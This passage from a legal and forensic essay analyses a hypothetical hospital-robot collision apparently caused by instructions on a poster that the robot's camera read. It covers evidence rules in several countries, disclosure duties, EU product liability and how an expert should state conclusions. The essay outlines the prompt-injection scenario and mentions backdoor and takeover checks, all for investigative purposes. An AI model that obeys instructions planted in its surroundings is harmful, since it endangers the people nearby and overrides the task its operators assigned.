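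*DPP v Lennon* (2006) suggests a court could reject the argument that the hospital, by building a robot to read signs, consented to its reading the attacker's sign. In that case, a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails, and the court held that a company that accepts email does not thereby consent to email sent to disrupt its system. The defence could still argue that taping paper to a wall is not an act in relation to a computer, and that a robot that read a sign and followed it was working normally.

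Consent also matters if the operator staged the attack. Under the Act, a person who is responsible for a computer and entitled to decide what may be done to it acts with authority. An operator with that power who hung the poster might therefore have committed no computer offence, and prosecutors would have to rely on the law of assault.

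## Presenting the findings in court

A judge decides which findings a jury may hear. In American federal courts, the side offering a record has to authenticate it by showing that it is what they say it is. A side offering an expert's conclusion must also show that it is reliable, which is much harder when the conclusion rests on the new methods of tracing an injected instruction.

### Authenticating the log

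Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the operator's lawyers need only offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is genuine. For machine records, they can do this under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". A hospital engineer could explain, for example, how the server saves each context and how often it loses one.

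Since 2017, a qualified person's written certificate has been able to replace that testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as the log of wheel commands. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, which an examiner normally verifies by comparing hashes. The other side must have notice of the certificate and a chance to challenge it.

A certificate doesn't establish that a log's contents are true. If software had falsified the robot's speed before the recorder saved it, the log could still satisfy both rules. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay on federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026, examines the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried's call to abolish Rule 901(b)(9). The rule's wording can mislead because it mentions accuracy, while judges apply the low standard for authenticity.

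The prosecution might say that the operator used AI to paint the poster into the saved picture. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a draft Rule 901(c) for such disputes. The prosecution would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the picture. The operator would then have to show that the picture was more likely than not authentic. Under the current rules, testimony from a witness who recognises the corridor may be enough for the jury to see the picture. The committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, has not decided whether the new rule is needed. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake.

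### Expert findings under Rule 702

Under Rule 702, the side calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. Some states use other tests.

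An attribution score, which ranks the passages that most affected a model's output, would be hard to defend in court. TracLLM and AttnTrace report error rates for long texts, but not for images such as a robot's pictures of a corridor.

The replay has a better chance of being admitted, because it measures how this model responds to this poster. The expert can report how many ordinary decisions the restored system reproduced and what happened when a harmless notice replaced the poster. A judge might still exclude the result if the provider had changed the model or the examiners had chosen their definition of a left turn after the replay.

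Demonstrations on other robots would help only if the defence can connect them with the collision. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a case that Furman cites, an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message, because nothing tied it to the messages in evidence. A court could exclude a video of BT6's robot dog for the same reason if no record shows an instruction in front of the hospital robot.

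The prosecution also needs to choose carefully who testifies about the findings. *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) limits when prosecutors can present one analyst's findings through another analyst's testimony. Courts disagree about whether the testifying expert may rely on the other analyst's findings at all, but most have said no. If an engineer at the model's provider runs the replay for the prosecution, that engineer should expect to testify.

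### Rule 707 and its stalled revision

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert uses AI to reach an opinion, but it is less clear what applies when no expert testifies. Suppose a hospital technician pastes the log into an AI model, prints the answer "The poster caused the collision" and takes the page to court. The technician can explain how to use the model but can't say whether its answer is reliable, and AI models used to read agent logs have produced claims that the records did not support.

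The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. The first version covered "machine-generated evidence", with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The revised version applies if evidence is "a product of artificial intelligence and is offered without an expert witness" but would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. The side offering the evidence must meet the same four requirements that apply to expert testimony. Meeting them "ordinarily requires" an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. The other side must receive reasonable notice.

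At the committee's meeting, a federal defender and Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor, distinguished between extracting data from a phone and using software to infer who the key contacts are. The same distinction applies between the hospital's raw log and conclusions drawn from it. The table applies the wording of the rules to the hospital case, but no court has ruled on the items in it.

| Item | Authentication | Rule 702 | Revised draft of Rule 707 |
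|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log of wheel commands | Engineer's testimony or a 902(13) certificate | Only if an expert interprets it | No, because it states no opinion |
| Copy of the server's drive | A 902(14) certificate with matching hashes | Only for opinions drawn from it | No |
| The model's explanation, "follow sign" | As part of the log | If an expert relies on it | Arguably, if offered alone to prove why the robot turned |
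| Attribution score | Proof of which tool and data produced it | Yes, if an expert presents it | Probably, if nobody with expertise presents it |
| Replay result | Proof of the model, inputs and outputs | Yes, if an expert presents it | Probably, if a technician offers only the count |
| AI-written account of the log | Proof of what the AI received and wrote | If an expert relies on it | Yes, if offered alone |

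The committee's draft note would also have judges ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether the opposing party can examine it. Even without the rule, an expert would be wise to prepare answers.

By the deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments on the proposed rule, of which three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the text would encourage lawyers to offer unreliable evidence. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. The Justice Department said that the problem of AI evidence without an expert had not yet appeared in court, but federal defenders said they were already seeing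 it.

Critics also feared that the rule would let parties avoid calling live experts. Roth replied in a letter, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, that "the status quo already allows this." She is right that the draft would add a check where a judge may now apply none. But her reply doesn't fully answer LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, which asks whether the other side can properly test such evidence at trial when it has no expert to cross-examine.

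On 7 May 2026 the committee unanimously agreed to hold the revised version for further study in the autumn. In its report to the parent committee's meeting on 3 and 4 June, it did not request action on the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule, in any form, was over three years from taking effect at the earliest.

The committee scheduled a symposium on both AI drafts for October. Since then, officials have apparently been "inching toward mothballing" the project amid disagreement over how to define AI and how much work the rules would create for litigators, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. A lawyer who wants to keep the technician's printout out of evidence must therefore rely on the existing rules.

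### The English presumption that the computer worked

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly when it produced a record, unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to prove that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found it impractical. The older common-law presumption then took its place.

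The presumption is best known for its part in the Post Office scandal. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many on the basis of shortfalls shown by Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause such shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the others by statute in 2024.

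The presumption was only one cause. Many defendants had pleaded guilty, and the Court of Appeal blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon properly and to disclose its problems. But the presumption made these failures more dangerous, because a defendant had to produce some evidence of a fault while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records.

An operator who alleges a takeover could face the same problem. Suppose the prosecution offers a log that records the operator's account sending the command to turn. The court presumes that the server recorded the command correctly. To challenge that, the operator needs evidence of an intruder, but the intruder may have deleted it, or the robot's maker may hold it. Once the operator produces some real evidence of a fault, such as a motor controller that disagrees with the log, the presumption no longer applies and the prosecution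 has to prove that the record is reliable.

The presumption could help the defence in a case of prompt injection. The operator claims only that the model followed instructions on a poster, not that the camera or the server malfunctioned. If the saved context includes an image of the poster, the operator can ask the court to presume that the server saved it properly. A prosecutor who calls the image a forgery would then need evidence of tampering.

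The Ministry of Justice invited evidence on reforming the presumption between January and April 2025. It suggested distinguishing evidence that software generates from material a device merely captures, such as photographs. That distinction is harder to apply to a robot, because its camera captures the poster but its software generates the plan. The consultation did not change the law, but in late 2026 lawyers on either side should check whether later legislation has done so before relying on the presumption.

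### Evidence in other people's hands

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors must give the defence any material evidence favourable to the accused that they or the police hold. English prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or assist the defence, and the police must pursue reasonable lines of inquiry whether they point towards or away from the suspect. Neither duty automatically covers the files of the company that runs the robot's model. The defence may need a court order against that company, which is harder to enforce if the company is abroad.

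The company is likely to claim trade secret protection. American courts have disagreed about such claims even over the same program, TrueAllele, which interprets mixed DNA samples. A California appeals court let its developer withhold the source code in *People v. Chubbs* (2015). In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court required the developer to let defence experts examine the code under a confidentiality order.

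To test the poster, the defence needs to run the same model version with the same hidden instructions. Source code would be of little use. The provider can allow the test through a private account without handing over the model, and a court could order this access and forbid the experts from sharing what they learn. But properly testing a claim that someone planted a backdoor may require the model's weights and a clean copy for comparison.

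Courts can do less about records that no longer exist. If American police lose evidence that might have helped the defence, the loss generally violates the constitutional right to due process only if the defendant proves bad faith (*Arizona v. Youngblood*, 1988). An English judge can halt a prosecution when missing evidence makes a fair trial impossible, but will usually let it continue and tell the jury to take the gap into account. If the server overwrote a picture before anyone asked for it, the case will probably continue.

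In American civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers the loss of electronic records that a party should have kept for a lawsuit it could foresee. If the loss harms the other side and nothing can replace the records, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. Before telling jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, the judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. The hospital could foresee a lawsuit once the visitor was on the floor at 14:04. If a buffer overwrote the lift footage at 13:59, the hospital would not have broken the rule. If an administrator wiped the server that evening, the hospital could lose the case as a result.

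### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals with missing evidence more firmly. It takes effect through each member state's law and applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it won't cover a robot already working in a hospital. An injured person can claim compensation for a defective product, including software, without proving fault. The main defendant is the maker. The hospital is not normally liable under the directive unless it has substantially modified the robot.

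Under Article 9, a visitor who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way, which would matter if the maker produced four million lines of robot messages. The maker can request evidence from the visitor too.

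Article 10 leaves the visitor to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but provides several presumptions.

| What the visitor can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The robot was defective |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The robot was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the injury | The robot was defective |
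| The robot was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The maker can rebut each presumption. The last presumption would help a visitor whose experts could not explain a model's decision even with the records.

Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the full context is on the hospital's server, the visitor must get it from the hospital under national procedure. If the maker designed the robot not to save anything, there is nothing to disclose, though the visitor may then find it easier to argue that proof is excessively difficult.

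Proving that a stranger planted the poster would not necessarily clear the maker of liability. Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim when a defect also contributed to the damage. The visitor could argue that a robot is defective if any sheet of paper can override its assigned route, and use the operator's replay to prove it.

England is outside the directive and keeps its Consumer Protection Act 1987, under which the claimant has to prove the defect without these presumptions.

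### Benavides v. Tesla

The lawsuits over the 2019 Key Largo crash show how recovered data can affect a civil trial, although nobody claimed that the car had been hacked. The driver, George McGee, had his foot on the accelerator while he reached for his dropped phone. His Tesla ran through a T-junction and struck a parked vehicle, which hit Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible and that pressing the accelerator had overridden the car's automatic speed control.

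Once the victims' lawyers obtained the collision file, which Tesla had said it did not have, their experts could reconstruct what the car had detected and done. Electrek reported that the car's map data marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, yet the steering stayed on and the car did not tell McGee to take over at once. This evidence let the lawyers argue about a specific design choice, when they would otherwise have had only McGee's admitted carelessness to point to.

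In August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable for a defective design and for failing to warn. It put the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla, or about $42.6 million. It assigned the other 67% to McGee, who had already settled. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

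The verdict does not bind other courts, but it matters to a hospital operator because the jury held Tesla partly responsible despite McGee's conduct. Similarly, even with proof that a stranger hung the poster, the operator might owe part of the damages for ignoring the maker's update, and the maker might owe part for the design.

### Writing the conclusion

An expert's report should give a separate confidence level for each finding. In their work on AI forensics, Dehghantanha and Homayoun tie confidence to the evidence the investigator could access. The operator's expert, who has the saved contexts and a cloud account but not the model's weights, might report with high confidence that the poster was in the context and with medium confidence that it caused the turn. That expert should report no more than low confidence that the model had no backdoor. The visitor's expert, who has only a few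 inputs and outputs, could describe a pattern but not confirm its cause.

The report should also say which of HANSARD's evidence requirements each finding meets.

| Claim | Evidence that HANSARD requires | Position in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| What the system recorded | A sealed log, even from one recorder | Met for the poster, the note and the plan |
| What caused the act | Replays with stated error margins | Met for the turn, if the replay matches the original system |
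| Who was responsible | Matching records from independent organisations | Not met, because four people could have hung the poster |

These schemes address different questions. An expert may have excellent access but lack a second organisation's records, or have both but be unable to reproduce the turn by replaying it.

The report should state the error rate of each test and where the figure comes from. For the replay, it should give the intervals around both turning rates, and the share of ordinary decisions that the restored system reproduced. For the takeover search, it should give how often the same search found a similar attack on a spare robot. If nobody has measured a rate, the report should say so.

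The expert's report should also list the alternative explanations the expert considered, the test that counted against each, and any explanations the expert did not test. For example, it should show that the expert compared the robot's map with its backup but had no clean copy of the model's weights.

English criminal courts are wary of reducing all the evidence to one number. In *R v Adams* (1996), a rape case that rested on DNA, the defence had invited jurors to use Bayes' theorem to combine the DNA with the other evidence. The Court of Appeal strongly disapproved, because it thought jurors should weigh such evidence by common sense. The 70% figure for a robot whose pictures nobody kept would meet the same objection, since it depends on someone's estimate of the odds that the poster was there. It is safer for the expert to report the two turning rates and let the jury assess the witnesses'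 evidence.

A properly limited conclusion might read:

> "The model turned left in 46 of 50 replays with the poster and in 1 of 50 without it. If the provider has identified the right model version, this strongly supports the view that the poster caused the turn. It does not show who hung the poster or why the robot failed to stop."

An overclaiming one might read:

> "Forensic analysis proves with 98% certainty that a hacker hijacked the robot, so the operator is not responsible."

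The limited sentence includes the counts, so the other side can check them, and the assumption that would undo the result if it were false. The other sentence applies a real figure, 98%, to the wrong claim. That figure is the estimated minimum probability that the poster was necessary for the turn. It does not measure whether a hacker was involved, because the operator could have hung the poster.

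Saying that the operator was "not responsible" goes further still, because responsibility depends on what the operator knew and did. In an American federal criminal trial, Rule 704(b) bars experts from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had the state of mind that the offence requires.

### Whether to exclude untested methods

No examiner has a record of correctly solving real injection attacks on robots, so a cautious judge could exclude the whole analysis. That caution would be reasonable, because courts accepted microscopic hair comparison for decades before anyone properly measured its errors. In 2015 the FBI acknowledged that its examiners had given flawed testimony about the method in at least 90% of the trial transcripts it had reviewed. A coloured chart of which words "caused" a robot to turn could impress jurors just as much, and cross-examination helps little if nobody in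 court knows how often such charts are wrong.

Excluding evidence can do more harm when the accused offers it. A prosecutor whose weak test is excluded may have other proof, but an operator whose robot really did follow instructions on a poster may have only the saved picture and the replay. If the judge excludes the replay, jurors will have to guess whether the poster could have caused the collision. The method also can't build up a record in court if every judge waits for another to admit it first.

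Each side can cite a US Supreme Court decision. In *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987), the Court struck down a blanket ban on testimony refreshed by hypnosis, because the ban had kept a defendant from giving her own account of a shooting. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), it upheld a ban on lie-detector results that a defendant wanted to use, partly because experts disagreed about their reliability. Like a lie-detector result, the replay is expert evidence, not the defendant's own memory. But the prosecution can rerun the replay with a different poster, model or number of runs, so it can test the result much better than anyone can test a past lie-detector session.

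This is a reason to judge each test by what its users have measured in the case at hand. A judge could admit the replay if the restored system reproduced nearly all of the robot's ordinary decisions and the prosecution had the same access to the model. If the system reproduced only 120 of 200 decisions, the judge could exclude the replay. The attribution score has not been checked in a comparable way on a robot's pictures, so the expert could use it to choose what to replay but should not show it to the jury as proof of cause.
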